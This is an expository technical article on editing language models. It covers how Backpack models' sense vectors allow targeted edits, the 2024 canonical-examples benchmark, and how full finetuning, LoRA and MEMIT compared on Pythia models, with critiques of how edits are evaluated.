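# Model editing with canonical examples and sense finetuning of Backpack language models

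## The Backpack language model and the hand edits of 2023

In *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a test of how precisely people can repair a language model, and ran it on several kinds of model. Each behaviour is taught with one simple example, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". The edited model is then tested on harder text, and its general error may rise only slightly. LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weight matrices, worked best of the three methods tried on ordinary models. The group then tested a Backpack, a model with several fixed vectors for every word. Training a handful of those vectors per example raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points under the strictest limit on general error, compared with 0.3 for the next best method. Adding the Backpack's changes to the output of GPT-J, an ordinary model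 35 times its size, gained 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for the best attempt to edit GPT-J itself.

Those last two results depend on the design of the Backpack, which dates from 2023 and which its designers first edited by hand.

### What a language model computes

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. The pieces are tokens: whole words, or fragments of rarer ones, from a fixed vocabulary. For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit $z$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

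$$p(w)=\frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds against any other token by $e$, about 2.7, whatever the scores were before.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, which number in the millions or billions, to lower the loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is $e$ raised to the loss. A loss of 3.0 is a perplexity of about 20, the same uncertainty as an even choice among 20 tokens. Finetuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller set of texts. Model editing aims to change one chosen behaviour and leave the rest as it was.

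Hewitt's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design* (2024), compares this aim with the repair of a hardware bug. In the 1990s, some Intel Pentium processors got certain divisions wrong. Engineers traced the fault to wrong entries in one component, and correcting them fixed the division without slowing the chip or breaking anything else. When a Microsoft chatbot declared its love to a journalist, there was no such component to find. Microsoft could retrain many or all of the model's parameters against that sort of behaviour, but with no assurance that this would stop it or leave the model's other behaviour intact.

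The difficulty has a lot to do with the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the prefix "The CEO believes that". A model may prefer "he" as a later pronoun, and replacing "CEO" with "nurse" flips the preference, so the bias presumably comes in with the word. Correcting the word once for all contexts is hard because a Transformer passes the vector for "CEO" through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from the other tokens and then transforms the mixture non-linearly. The remaining layers combine any change to that vector, or to a weight matrix in a middle layer, with the rest of the text, so the change may have the intended effect in one sentence and a quite different effect in another.

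### From sense vectors to a prediction

The Backpack uses a Transformer only to set how much each earlier word counts toward the prediction.

The model's first component is a set of 16 sense vectors for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, or 804,112 vectors of 768 numbers each. Storing them as independent parameters would take about 620 million parameters. The designers instead used a small feed-forward network that computes a token's 16 senses from its ordinary embedding (its single basic vector), which takes 46 million. The network's input doesn't include the surrounding text, so the senses of "nurse" are the same in every sentence, and after training one can look them up in a table.

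The second component is the context weights. A 124M-parameter Transformer processes the text so far and assigns a non-negative weight $\alpha$ to each of the 16 senses at each earlier position. For each sense index, the weights sum to one across the positions.

The model then adds up all the sense vectors of all the tokens so far, each multiplied by its weight. After a hundred tokens that is a sum of 1,600 vectors:

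$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{16}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell$$

Here $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, $C(x_j)_\ell$ is its $\ell$-th sense vector, and $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ is the weight of that sense in the prediction made at position $i$. The model then multiplies the sum $o_i$ by the embedding matrix $E$ to compare it with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, which softmax converts into probabilities.

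Every step after the weights is linear, so the multiplication by $E$ can move inside the sum:

$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{16}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,\bigl(E^\top C(x_j)_\ell\bigr)$$

The term in brackets is a list of 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, that does not depend on context. In *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Sun and Hewitt (2023) describe this list as what a sense means, and say that context determines only how important that meaning is.

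Editing a sense is attractive because the effect on the logits differs between contexts only in scale. Suppose someone changes a sense of "nurse" so that, at a weight of 1, it adds 2 to the logit of "he" and 1 to the logit of "doctor". Where the context gives that sense a weight of 0.3, the edit adds 0.6 and 0.3. Because weights cannot be negative, an edit that raises the logit of "he" in one sentence cannot lower it in another. The edit also leaves the weights unchanged, since the Transformer computes them from the embeddings and not the senses. The effect on probabilities still varies, because it also depends on the logits of the other words at that point. Where the weight is close to zero, the edit has almost no effect.

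In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of models built to be understandable, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) count a method as intrinsic when its interpretable parts are part of the computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. Sense vectors clearly meet that condition. Whether people can also understand them depends on what training encodes in them.

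Training does not specify what each sense should encode. To inspect a sense, a researcher lists the tokens it scores highest. For the word "science", the top tokens for sense 3 include "fiction", "literacy" and "denial", which often directly follow the word. Sense 10 has "settled" and fragments of it, as in "settled science"; sense 8 has "experiments", "clones" and "rats"; and sense 7 has "replication" and "citation". Sense 9 has "religion" at the top but also "hydra" and the fragment "nec", for no obvious reason. The senses resemble different kinds of prediction that a word can support, rather than dictionary senses. Some of these roles recur across words: sense 3 scores "cutter" highly for "pizza" and "rate" highly for "interest". Hewitt and colleagues caution that a short list of top words shows little of a sense, since each sense scores the whole vocabulary.

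### The price, and the question of scale

A Backpack needs parameters for its senses in addition to those of its Transformer. The largest Backpack of 2023 had 170M parameters, 124M for the context weights and 46M for the senses, and its designers compared it with a plain Transformer of 124M. Both models trained on about 52 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, making five passes through it.

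| | Backpack, 170M | Transformer, 124M |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText perplexity (lower is better) | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Wikitext perplexity (lower is better) | 40.9 | 42.2 |
| LAMBADA accuracy, % (long-range word prediction) | 37.5 | 34.9 |
| BLiMP accuracy, % (grammatical judgement) | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| Seconds per forward pass | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The Backpack needed 46M extra parameters and about 1.4 times the computing time to match the Transformer on general text. It was better at predicting words from distant context and clearly worse on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence over a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The paper does not explain this difference. In shorter runs with a smaller model, adding senses improved perplexity from about 38.5 with one sense per token to 29.3 with four and 26.0 with sixteen.

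Backpacks did worse than Transformers when Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) compared them at equal size in *Differential Backpack Language Models*. At about 70M parameters, trained on Wikipedia text, the Backpack had a perplexity of 24.60 and the Transformer 21.09. At 350M, trained on OpenWebText, the figures were 20.48 and 18.02. Much of the gap at 70M seems to come from depth, because parameters used for senses are not available for layers. A Transformer cut down to the Backpack's eight layers, with no senses, scored 23.38. That is still better than the Backpack, whereas the Backpacks of 2023 matched or beat the Transformers inside them. The two studies differ in data and length of training, and Hewitt and colleagues had noticed that Backpacks take longer to converge, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

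Skianis and colleagues also narrowed the gap, to 23.52 at 70M, by allowing negative context weights, which let the context suppress a sense. One can still read off exactly what each sense contributes. However, the direction of an edit's effect is no longer guaranteed, so an edit that raises a word's score in one sentence may lower it in another.

All of these models are tiny by current standards. Their designers called it a "fundamental uncertainty" whether Backpacks would remain viable alternatives to Transformers at larger scales, and said they did not know whether a Backpack is as expressive as a Transformer. The largest Backpacks since then appear to be those of Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026), who in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* trained English Backpacks around GPT-2 networks of 345M and 762M parameters and then adapted them to Indonesian and Swahili. Average accuracy on three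 reasoning and reading tasks rose by about 2.2 points from the smallest model to the largest, which is mildly encouraging. However, the larger models were not compared with plain Transformers of matching size, so the experiment does not show whether the gap between Backpacks and Transformers grows or shrinks with scale. The researchers also deliberately kept their models below a billion parameters.

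Converting an existing model would take less compute than training a large Backpack from scratch, but attempts so far have failed. In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) tried several recipes on SmolLM2, an ordinary model with 360M parameters. Its perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357, even when they left the original network unchanged and trained only the new sense parts. They explain that the vectors the original model predicts from spread over hundreds of directions (287 to capture 95% of the variance), which a mixture of a few dozen sense vectors cannot easily cover. They do not claim this proves conversion is impossible. Their remedy adds a sense pathway beside the frozen model, which keeps perplexity at 25.09, but then only part of the prediction passes through the senses.

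The other doubt in 2023 was whether the design would work in languages whose tokens are further from words, since senses belong to tokens and a fragment such as "nec" has no meaning of its own to interpret or edit. Sun and Hewitt tested this on Chinese, with single characters as tokens. Their 134M Backpack reached a perplexity of 9.18, slightly worse than the 8.87 of a 104M Transformer, and training was less stable. Even so, characters that together form a word tended to receive similar weights wherever the word appeared, so the word had a fairly steady meaning even though no single token carried it. Sun and Hewitt could also again trace a gender bias to particular character senses and reduce it. In a harder test, Cruz and colleagues adapted an English Backpack to Chinese while keeping the English tokenizer. Their model finished 6.2 and 5.3 points behind a small Chinese-only model on two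 of three tasks, but that tokenizer splits Chinese into meaningless pieces and would presumably hurt any architecture.

### Two edits by hand

Hewitt and colleagues looked through the senses of profession nouns and noticed that sense 10 often held a gender stereotype. For "nurse" it strongly raised "She" and lowered "himself" and "his", and for "developer" it lowered "She" and "herself". The same sense number can hold unrelated content for other words, such as "settled" for "science". To edit the model, they multiplied sense 10 of the profession nouns by a number less than one.

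To measure the result, they put 40 profession nouns into 13 sentence openings, such as "My CEO said that", which either "he" or "she" could acceptably follow. For each opening, they divided the larger of the two pronouns' probabilities by the smaller, then averaged the ratios. A model with no preference scores 1.

The unedited Backpack scored 4.34. Removing sense 10 entirely lowered the score to 2.88, and tuning the fraction removed for each noun, on a separate set of openings, lowered it to 2.16, which is 65% of the distance to 1. The plain Transformer started at 7.02. For the nearest equivalent edit, the researchers took the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she" as a gender direction and removed it from the noun's embedding. This lowered the score to 6.72, or 5% of the distance to 1, while tuning the amount per noun left it at 7.02. These percentages are a better comparison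 than the final scores because the Backpack was less biased before editing, a difference for which the researchers had no strong hypothesis. A more elaborate edit might also have worked better on the Transformer.

The second edit changed a fact by associating the MacBook with HP instead of Apple. It removed the component of each "MacBook" sense vector that pointed towards the embedding of "Apple" and added a corresponding amount of "HP". Senses unrelated to Apple did not change. The edited model then continued a sentence about the MacBook with "HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy" and went on to describe HP's product launches. A similar edit moved the quarterback Tom Brady from the Patriots to the Colts. "Backpack Language Models" presents a few printed samples as a qualitative proof of concept. It does not count how often the new association appeared or check whether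 the model still got other facts about MacBooks right.

Both edits required a person to read the word lists, notice that sense 10 mattered, and decide how to change it, an approach that does not scale well to 804,112 vectors. Side effects also went largely unmeasured. The authors did not score text quality for either edit, but they did in a third demonstration, where they steered generated text towards a topic by strengthening related senses. At a setting where about 24% of the texts were on the topic, the Backpack scored 0.90 on a quality scale with a maximum of 1, and a slower steering method on the Transformer scored 0.81.

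Three years later, Skianis and colleagues supplied a formula for choosing which sense to change in the gender edit. It picks the sense whose scores for "he" and "she" differ most, which works when the experimenter already knows which two words are at issue. In an ordinary Backpack of 170M parameters, removing that sense from 20 profession nouns cut their measure of bias by 30.8% and changed perplexity on general text by less than 0.004. Professions make up a small part of general text, however, so an edit could ruin the predictions in every sentence about nurses without changing the average much. They therefore also measured how far the probabilities of all the ungendered words shifted in the edited predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Making the sense's contribution negative, a slightly stronger edit than removal, gave a divergence of 0.173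 in the ordinary Backpack and 0.056 in the version with signed weights, which also lost more of its bias (39.7% against 31.4%). These results come from single training runs, and at 70M parameters the ordinary Backpack did better.

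## The test of 2023 and 2024: one example, harder evaluation, a limit on side effects

The hand edits of 2023 came with a few printed samples and one bias score, which is too little to tell whether one editing method is better than another. Judging that requires measuring both how well an edit fixes the problem and how much it damages the model's other behaviour. Hewitt compares editing a model to giving a patient medicine, which should fix the problem and break nothing else. The damage is probably harder to measure, because almost anything in a language model's behaviour could change and nobody can check all of it.

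The first version of the test, from December 2023, appeared in *Teaching language models with canonical examples* by Hewitt, Chen and colleagues. An edited model had to apply each lesson in natural text, keep its loss within a bound, and do well on hard negatives, which are texts close to the edited behaviour where the edit should not apply. They presented the paper at the R0-FoMo workshop (2023), which gave it an honorable mention for its best paper award.

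The longer February 2024 version kept the first two requirements but dropped the one on hard negatives. Hewitt and colleagues reported those results separately and set no threshold, because it is less clear how much change to allow there. A method can therefore rank first on success rate even if it overgeneralizes, which only the separate results would show. The work later became a chapter of the thesis, and Hewitt's publication list still gives the 2024 paper as a preprint.

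### The rules

A canonical example consists of a prefix $x$, one or two continuations, and a loss function that expresses what the editor wants. This task loss is separate from the model's loss on general text. For "The capital of Chad is", the wanted continuation $y^A$ is "N'Djamena" and the task loss is $-\log p(y^A\mid x)$, which falls as the name becomes more probable. An example for a stereotype has only an unwanted continuation $y^B$, so the task loss is $\log p(y^B\mid x)$, which falls as that continuation becomes less probable. For "The nurse said", the continuations are "she" and "he", and the task loss is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities, which is zero when the two are equally likely.

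An editing method receives a model and a training set of such examples, and returns a new model. The evaluation set contains harder texts, each with a threshold $\delta$, and the new model succeeds on a text when its task loss there is below the threshold:

$$s_i=\mathbf{1}\{\mathcal{L}_i(x_i,y_i^A,y_i^B)<\delta_i\}$$

The success rate is the average of $s_i$. Hewitt and colleagues use thresholds because natural text rarely has a single correct continuation. After "The capital of Mauritius is", a good model should also give some probability to "the" and "near". They therefore count a capital as known when it gets at least 20% of the probability, which corresponds to $\delta=-\log 0.2\approx 1.6$.

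The loss limit $\epsilon$ restricts which models a method may return:

$$\frac{\text{loss on general text after editing}}{\text{loss on general text before editing}}\le 1+\epsilon$$

The paper uses three limits on the relative rise in loss: 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. A model that starts with a loss of 3.0 may rise to 3.003, 3.0003 or 3.00003. Even the loosest limit lets perplexity rise only from 20.09 to 20.15. The limit is relative because a rise of 0.01 means more for a model with a loss of 2.3 than for one with a loss of 3.4.

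Each behaviour has one example, but a method learns all the examples in a dataset together. The limit on side effects applies to the resulting model, so it is the same for a dataset of 1,053 stereotypes as for one of 20 careers.

### Six kinds of lesson

Three of the datasets are new and three adapt existing ones. The numbers below are for the test sets.

| Task | Training example | Harder text | Success means | Training examples | Evaluation texts |
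|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country capitals | "The capital of Romania is Bucuresti" | A paragraph about Romania that leads up to the name of its capital | At least 20% probability on the capital | 119 | 583 |
| Company CEOs | "The CEO of Renault is Luca de Meo" | A paragraph about Renault, ending "This brings us to" | At least 5% on the name | 86 | 403 |
| Stereotypes (StereoSet) | "An aspect of researchers is coldhearted" (unwanted) | "Researchers can be coldhearted" | Less than 0.1% on the stereotype | 1,053 | 1,053 |
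| Pronouns for careers | "The nurse said", then "she" or "he" | "I went over to talk to the nurse;", then "she" or "he" | The two probabilities within a factor of 1.5 | 20 | 360 |
| Recent entities | A paragraph by GPT-4 about the singer Phoebe Bridgers | The opening of her Wikipedia article, up to "Born in" (Pasadena) | At least 5% on the missing name | 76 | 486 |
| Hard syntax | "The pilots screen incoming flight data", not "screens" | "The author that likes the assistants screens new documentaries frequently", not "screen" | Correct verb form at least 16 times as probable | 240 | 360 |

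The paper gives the last threshold as $\delta=\log 16$, which has the wrong sign. The task loss for hard syntax is $-\log\,[p(y^A\mid x)/p(y^B\mid x)]$, so a threshold of $\log 16$ would pass a model that made the wrong verb form 15 times as probable as the correct one. The paper's text describes the rule as 16 times more probability on the correct form, which corresponds to $-\log 16$.

The added difficulty of the evaluation varies a lot between tasks. For capitals, the text grows from about 10 tokens in training to about 110 in evaluation. The stereotype evaluation sentences are slightly shorter than the training examples, and "Researchers can be coldhearted" doesn't look very different from "An aspect of researchers is coldhearted". For recent entities, GPT-4 wrote each training paragraph without any indication of which facts the evaluation would use, so a paragraph about Bridgers's rise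 in alternative music may never mention Pasadena. An edit may therefore fail because its training text didn't contain the answer.

### Hard negatives

Suppose a method teaches a model that the capital of Japan is Tokyo by making "Tokyo" more probable wherever "Japan" has appeared. The success rate goes up, but the model also makes more mistakes about the rest of Japan. The hard negatives for capitals test for these mistakes. One describes the traditional temples that Japan has preserved throughout a certain city, and the right continuation is "Kyoto". The examples for careers teach the model to balance "he" and "she" when the text leaves the question open. One hard negative for careers describes a nurse and "her steady hands" and then calls for another pronoun. Because "her" already indicates the nurse's gender, a model that still balances "he" and "she" has overgeneralized.

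The score is the change in the negative log-probability of the right continuation, so lower is better. Hewitt and colleagues considered penalizing any departure from the original model's predictions but decided against it, because getting better at predicting "Kyoto" does no harm.

Each set of hard negatives covers one kind of mistake. For capitals, stereotypes, careers and verbs, the texts test something else about items in the training set. For companies and recent entities, they test items outside the training set, such as the CEO of WeWork. None of the sets tests whether learning 119 capitals damages the model's knowledge of other countries' capitals, or whether the model now names Luca de Meo as Renault's founder. The stereotype set, which the authors call particularly tricky, asks for dictionary definitions of the groups. It would not reveal whether a model had become unable to call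 anyone coldhearted, even when the description fits, as it might for a villain in a novel.

### Tuning on one set of lessons, testing on another

Editing methods have settings, such as the learning rate, and with limits this tight the results depend heavily on them. Hewitt and colleagues chose the settings on one set of examples and tested them on another, because they thought the common design, which uses different texts about the same examples, might fit the settings to those examples. For each task, they built two pairs of training and evaluation sets. They chose settings with the first pair, then used them to train on the second pair's examples and reported the success rate on its evaluation texts. For careers, this means tuning on 20 occupations and testing on another 20.

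Training runs for at most ten passes through the examples. The researchers keep the model from the last pass within the loss limit, or from the pass chosen during validation if that is earlier. The reported success rate therefore estimates how well a recipe works on lessons nobody tuned it for, which is roughly the situation an engineer faces after finding a new fault.

### What can slip through

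Hewitt writes of the loss limit that "on average, very little can have changed in the model". But as with the gender edits, a small average change can include severe damage to rare words. With a starting loss of 3.0 and the middle limit, loss may rise by an average of 0.0003 per token. If all the damage falls on one token in 10,000, the loss at each of those tokens can rise by 3, which makes the correct word about 20 times less probable. The strictest limit allows the same damage at one token in 100,000. The edits target country names and professions, few of which are much more common than that. Improvements on other tokens can also offset the harm in the average, which allows more of it.

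The choice of general text also affects which side effects the test can detect. The researchers measure the limit on a portion of OpenWebText, whose pages date from 2019 or before. The recent entities are people and things that became important after that, so damage to predictions about them would barely show up. Hard negatives partly fill these gaps, but only for errors that someone thought of in advance.

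A separate weakness is that OpenAI's GPT models wrote much of the evaluation text. For capitals, the prompt called for a "varied, interesting paragraph" that names the country, mentions the idea of a capital, makes it "rather clear" that the capital is coming and then names it. The model wrote five paragraphs per country in one conversation, so the 583 texts cover only 119 facts, in a fairly uniform style (Romania's capital is "enveloped by a tapestry of intriguing architecture"). They also make the question plainer than most writing does. GPT models paraphrased many of the career sentences and completed the syntax ones, but the evaluation texts for recent entities come from Wikipedia and those for stereotypes from StereoSet.

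### Editing tests since 2025

These faults look modest compared with those of the usual editing benchmarks. Researchers have traditionally tested an edit on the prompt used to make it, on paraphrases of that prompt, and on unrelated prompts, according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edits in conditions closer to ordinary use. They collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets. For each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they took the questions the model got wrong, edited in the right answers with six methods, and had another language model grade what the edited models wrote.

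On one of them, Llama-2-7b-chat, the edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. Results varied widely between methods. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module, succeeded only 1.2% of the time. MEMIT, which writes many facts at once into a Transformer's feed-forward layers, reached 55%, and a form of finetuning had the best result at 61%.

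Yang and colleagues traced the difference to four testing practices. Researchers tested with the same prompt they had edited. They used teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer while scoring the later ones. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer and gave credit for partial matches. On Llama-3-8b with bare questions, MEMIT's success fell from 88.6% to 46.1% when the model's answer ran to its natural end instead of being cut off. Edited models often began correctly and then repeated themselves or added something false. Some of this may be rambling that an unedited base model would also produce.

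The 2024 test avoids two of the habits completely, since its evaluation texts differ from the training examples and the whole name has to reach the threshold. Teacher forcing is also much less of a problem. Scoring "Port Louis" requires supplying "Port" before scoring "Louis", but the two probabilities are multiplied, so a model that would rarely begin with "Port" gets a low score. The cut-off remains, because the test ignores any text after the name. The thresholds are also lenient. A model can pass the test for a company while giving 95% of the probability to continuations other than the right CEO, although some of these will be harmless.

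Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another. The methods other than finetuning averaged 9.3% success, and all the methods together averaged 21.3% on preserving unrelated answers. MEMIT did best when it received all the edits in one batch, as in the canonical-example test, but no method reached 30% on Llama-3-8b at any batch size. Under a loss limit, a method may not return a badly damaged model, so it has to stop early or change less, and the failure shows up as a small gain.

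Later papers have tested edits in different ways. *EtCon* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to grade edited models' answers, with 1,000 edits from each of four benchmarks. *ALOE* (2026) required exact matches in generated answers after up to 1,301 edits. Under that test, MEMIT lost almost all its success on one standard benchmark with two Llama models. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) kept teacher forcing but added free generation because teacher forcing overestimates usable knowledge. It also tested whether a model could reason from the new fact, which the test of 2024 does not do. *KLOD* (2026) still scored edits with teacher forcing and token-by-token matches.

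Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that editing benchmarks lack negative cases, and their tests are the closest parallel to hard negatives. For example, they edited models to give English as the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, then prompted them with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The edited models continued with "English" with high confidence. All nine editing methods collapsed in this way on all four datasets. Models edited on the negated sentence also tended to produce "English" when tested on the positive one, which suggests that the edits tied the name to the answer largely regardless of the words in between. Success also dropped significantly when models had to judge the new fact true or false.

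Hewitt and colleagues include no negated prompts among their hard negatives, and this omission matters particularly for a Backpack. If an edit to a sense of "Mauritius" raises the score of "Port Louis", the edited sense raises it after both "is" and "is not". Only the context weights can make the increase smaller after "is not".

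## How full finetuning, LoRA and MEMIT did on ordinary Transformers

Hewitt and colleagues first ran their test on ordinary Transformers, which have no sense vectors to edit. They compared full finetuning, LoRA and MEMIT, which differ in which weights they can change and how they compute the change.

### Full finetuning with a penalty

Full finetuning adjusts every parameter of the model by gradient descent to lower the task loss on the canonical examples. A model with billions of parameters can learn 119 capitals in countless ways, most of which would disturb something else. The researchers therefore added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions:

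$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(x,y^A,y^B)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $T$ is the set of canonical examples, $R$ is a sample of general text, and $\lambda$, between 0.1 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the edited model $p_\theta$ with the original $p_{\theta_0}$ over the whole vocabulary:

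$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_w p_\theta(w)\log\frac{p_\theta(w)}{p_{\theta_0}(w)}$$

A word that goes from 0.1% to 20% adds about 1.06 to this sum, while one that goes from 20% to 21% adds 0.01. The penalty is heaviest when the edited model promotes words that the original model gave very low probability, as it would if "Port Louis" started turning up in unrelated text. The penalty counts every shift in the predictions, including improvements, whereas the loss limit depends only on the probability of the actual next token. The researchers took the text for the penalty and the limit from separate portions of OpenWebText. In early experiments they also tried restraining individual parameters, but the KL penalty worked better.

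### LoRA

In LoRA, the original weight matrix $W$ stays fixed and training produces an addition to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 4 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 1,000 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,000, so training adjusts only 40,000 numbers. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unedited model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method largely to save memory. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, it reduced training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

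In model editing, LoRA is attractive for a different reason: it can express fewer changes than full finetuning, so it may overfit less to a single example. But the restriction was sometimes loose. The 2024 search allowed ranks up to 256, and at that rank the matrix above would have 1.28 million trainable numbers, about a third as many as the original matrix.

Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which move information between tokens. Hewitt and colleagues instead adapted the feed-forward matrices, which process each token's vector separately, because earlier research had described these layers as a kind of memory. They used the same KL penalty as in full finetuning, and used the search to choose how many layers to change, from 10% to 90%, centred on the middle of the model.

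### MEMIT

MEMIT changes some of the same matrices, but it calculates the change from a theory of how Transformers recall facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes what happens when a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Early layers gather the name into the vector for its last token, "Jordan". A range of feed-forward layers then adds stored facts about him to that vector, and attention later carries them to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "basketball". The researchers identified these feed-forward layers as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J by causal tracing, which measures how much each internal vector contributes to the right prediction and how much of that contribution depends on the feed-forward layers.

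Suppose the new answer should be "baseball". Before changing any weights, MEMIT uses gradient descent to find a vector $\delta$ that makes "baseball" as probable as possible when added to $h$, the hidden state of "Jordan" at layer 8 (the token's vector at that layer). It puts various random texts in front of the prompt during this search so that $\delta$ works in more than one context. The target hidden state is $z=h+\delta$.

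MEMIT then changes the weights so that the model produces $z$ by itself. It treats the second matrix of each feed-forward layer as a memory that maps an input vector, the key, to an output. Starting at layer 3, it changes the output for the key of "Jordan" to supply a sixth of the difference needed to reach $z$. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the hidden states after changing each layer, since each change affects the layers above it.

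For many facts at once, the change to one layer's matrix has a closed formula:

$$\Delta=RK^\top\bigl(C+KK^\top\bigr)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys of the new facts, the columns of $R$ are the additions wanted in the output, and $C$ summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces. This is a least-squares compromise between giving the new outputs and preserving the old ones, and scaling up $C$ favours the old ones. For a single fact with key $k$ and wanted addition $r$, the edit changes the output for any other key $x$ by

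$$\Delta x=\bigl(k^\top(C+kk^\top)^{-1}x\bigr)\,r$$

The bracketed term is a single number that tends to be large when $x$ resembles $k$, so the edit acts mainly where the model produces a key like the one for "Jordan".

MEMIT was built for facts. For stereotypes, pronouns and verbs, Hewitt and colleagues replaced the objective in its first step with the task loss.

### Results on the Pythia models

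The experiment used seven Pythia models with 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. These are Transformers trained on the same collection of text. For each combination of task, model and method, the researchers tried ten random settings. They then used the best setting on new lessons and averaged the success rates over ten random seeds. The edited models had to stay within the middle loss limit of 0.0001.

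LoRA did best on average and at most model sizes. Full finetuning did worst. Editing brought substantial gains on some tasks, such as hard syntax, but no method helped meaningfully with stereotypes or recent entities, whose training paragraphs may lack the tested fact. On stereotypes and pronouns, models below a billion parameters had little to gain because they did very well before editing. Hewitt and colleagues infer that these models hadn't yet learned the biases. Larger models started out better on facts and syntax but worse on stereotypes.

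The researchers suggest that full finetuning did badly because it cannot confine its changes to one part of the model. Numerical precision is another possible explanation. They ran full finetuning and LoRA on Pythia in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so smaller changes can be lost to rounding. Their optimizer, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, and the learning rates they tried for full finetuning ran from 0.0001 down to about 0.000000003. If they also stored the weights in bfloat16, most of these settings would have left all but the smallest weights unchanged. LoRA would be affected much less, because its matrix $B$ starts at zero, where bfloat16 can represent tiny changes. This would fit the later results on the Backpack, where they used 32-bit numbers and full finetuning did slightly better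 than LoRA.

The hyperparameter search was also small, with ten random draws to cover learning rates that differed by a factor of about 30,000, together with the other settings. The researchers attribute the high variance in their results to the difficulty of finding good hyperparameters. LoRA's lead is more convincing because it held across most model sizes, but small differences on a single task and model probably mean little.

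Damage on the hard negatives, which the paper reports for Pythia at the looser limit of 0.001, was mostly negligible compared with the differences between model sizes. The exception was pronouns, where LoRA and full finetuning made models noticeably worse at repeating the right pronoun for a nurse already referred to as "her". MEMIT did the least damage overall and usually improved results on the hard negatives slightly, perhaps because it made all texts resembling the training examples a little more probable. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that LoRA overgeneralizes somewhat and MEMIT undergeneralizes. This makes MEMIT's limited damage only weak evidence in its favor, because a method that achieves little will usually also do little harm.

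### Marking the subject

MEMIT requires as input the words that name the subject of a fact. The other methods received only a prefix and a continuation, so to treat all the methods equally, the researchers gave MEMIT the whole prefix as the subject. For "The capital of Romania is", this made the last token of the subject "is" instead of "Romania".

According to MEMIT's theory, this puts the edit in the wrong place. The edit attaches the new fact to the key the model produces at "is", after those words. An evaluation paragraph that mentions Romania early and ends with "lies the city of" may never produce a similar key. But it does contain "Romania", and an edit attached there can take effect wherever the name appears.

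Hewitt and colleagues therefore ran MEMIT again with the subject marked, which they call the oracle setting. The gains on the 6.9B Pythia model, in percentage points and within the same loss limit, were:

| Task | Whole prefix as subject | Subject marked |
|---|---|---|
| Country capitals | 2.7 | 21.0 |
| Company CEOs | 1.7 | 21.8 |
| Pronouns for careers | 7.3 | 32.2 |
| Stereotypes | −0.1 | 0.8 |
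| Hard syntax | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The average over these five tasks rose from 2.6 to 15.1 points. The improvement on pronouns surprised the researchers because MEMIT was designed for facts, though "nurse" is a subject much as "Romania" is, and it recurs in the evaluation sentences. In hard syntax, however, the evaluation sentences reuse the training verbs but can pair them with other nouns, so an edit attached to "pilots" does nothing for "The author that likes the assistants screens".

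Ranking LoRA above MEMIT is fair if an editor supplies only strings. That is the more general case, and some behaviours, such as verb agreement, have no obvious subject to mark. But someone who writes "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis" can easily mark "Mauritius" as the subject, and the country and company examples follow templates in which the position of the name is known. For such edits, the ranking probably reverses. On GPT-J, LoRA gained 11.1 points on capitals, 16.6 on companies and 2.3 on pronouns within the same limit, all less than MEMIT gained with marked subjects on Pythia, a different model of similar size. LoRA had a smaller disadvantage of its own, since it trained on the bare sentences while MEMIT placed random text in front of them.

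### Has insight into models helped to repair them?

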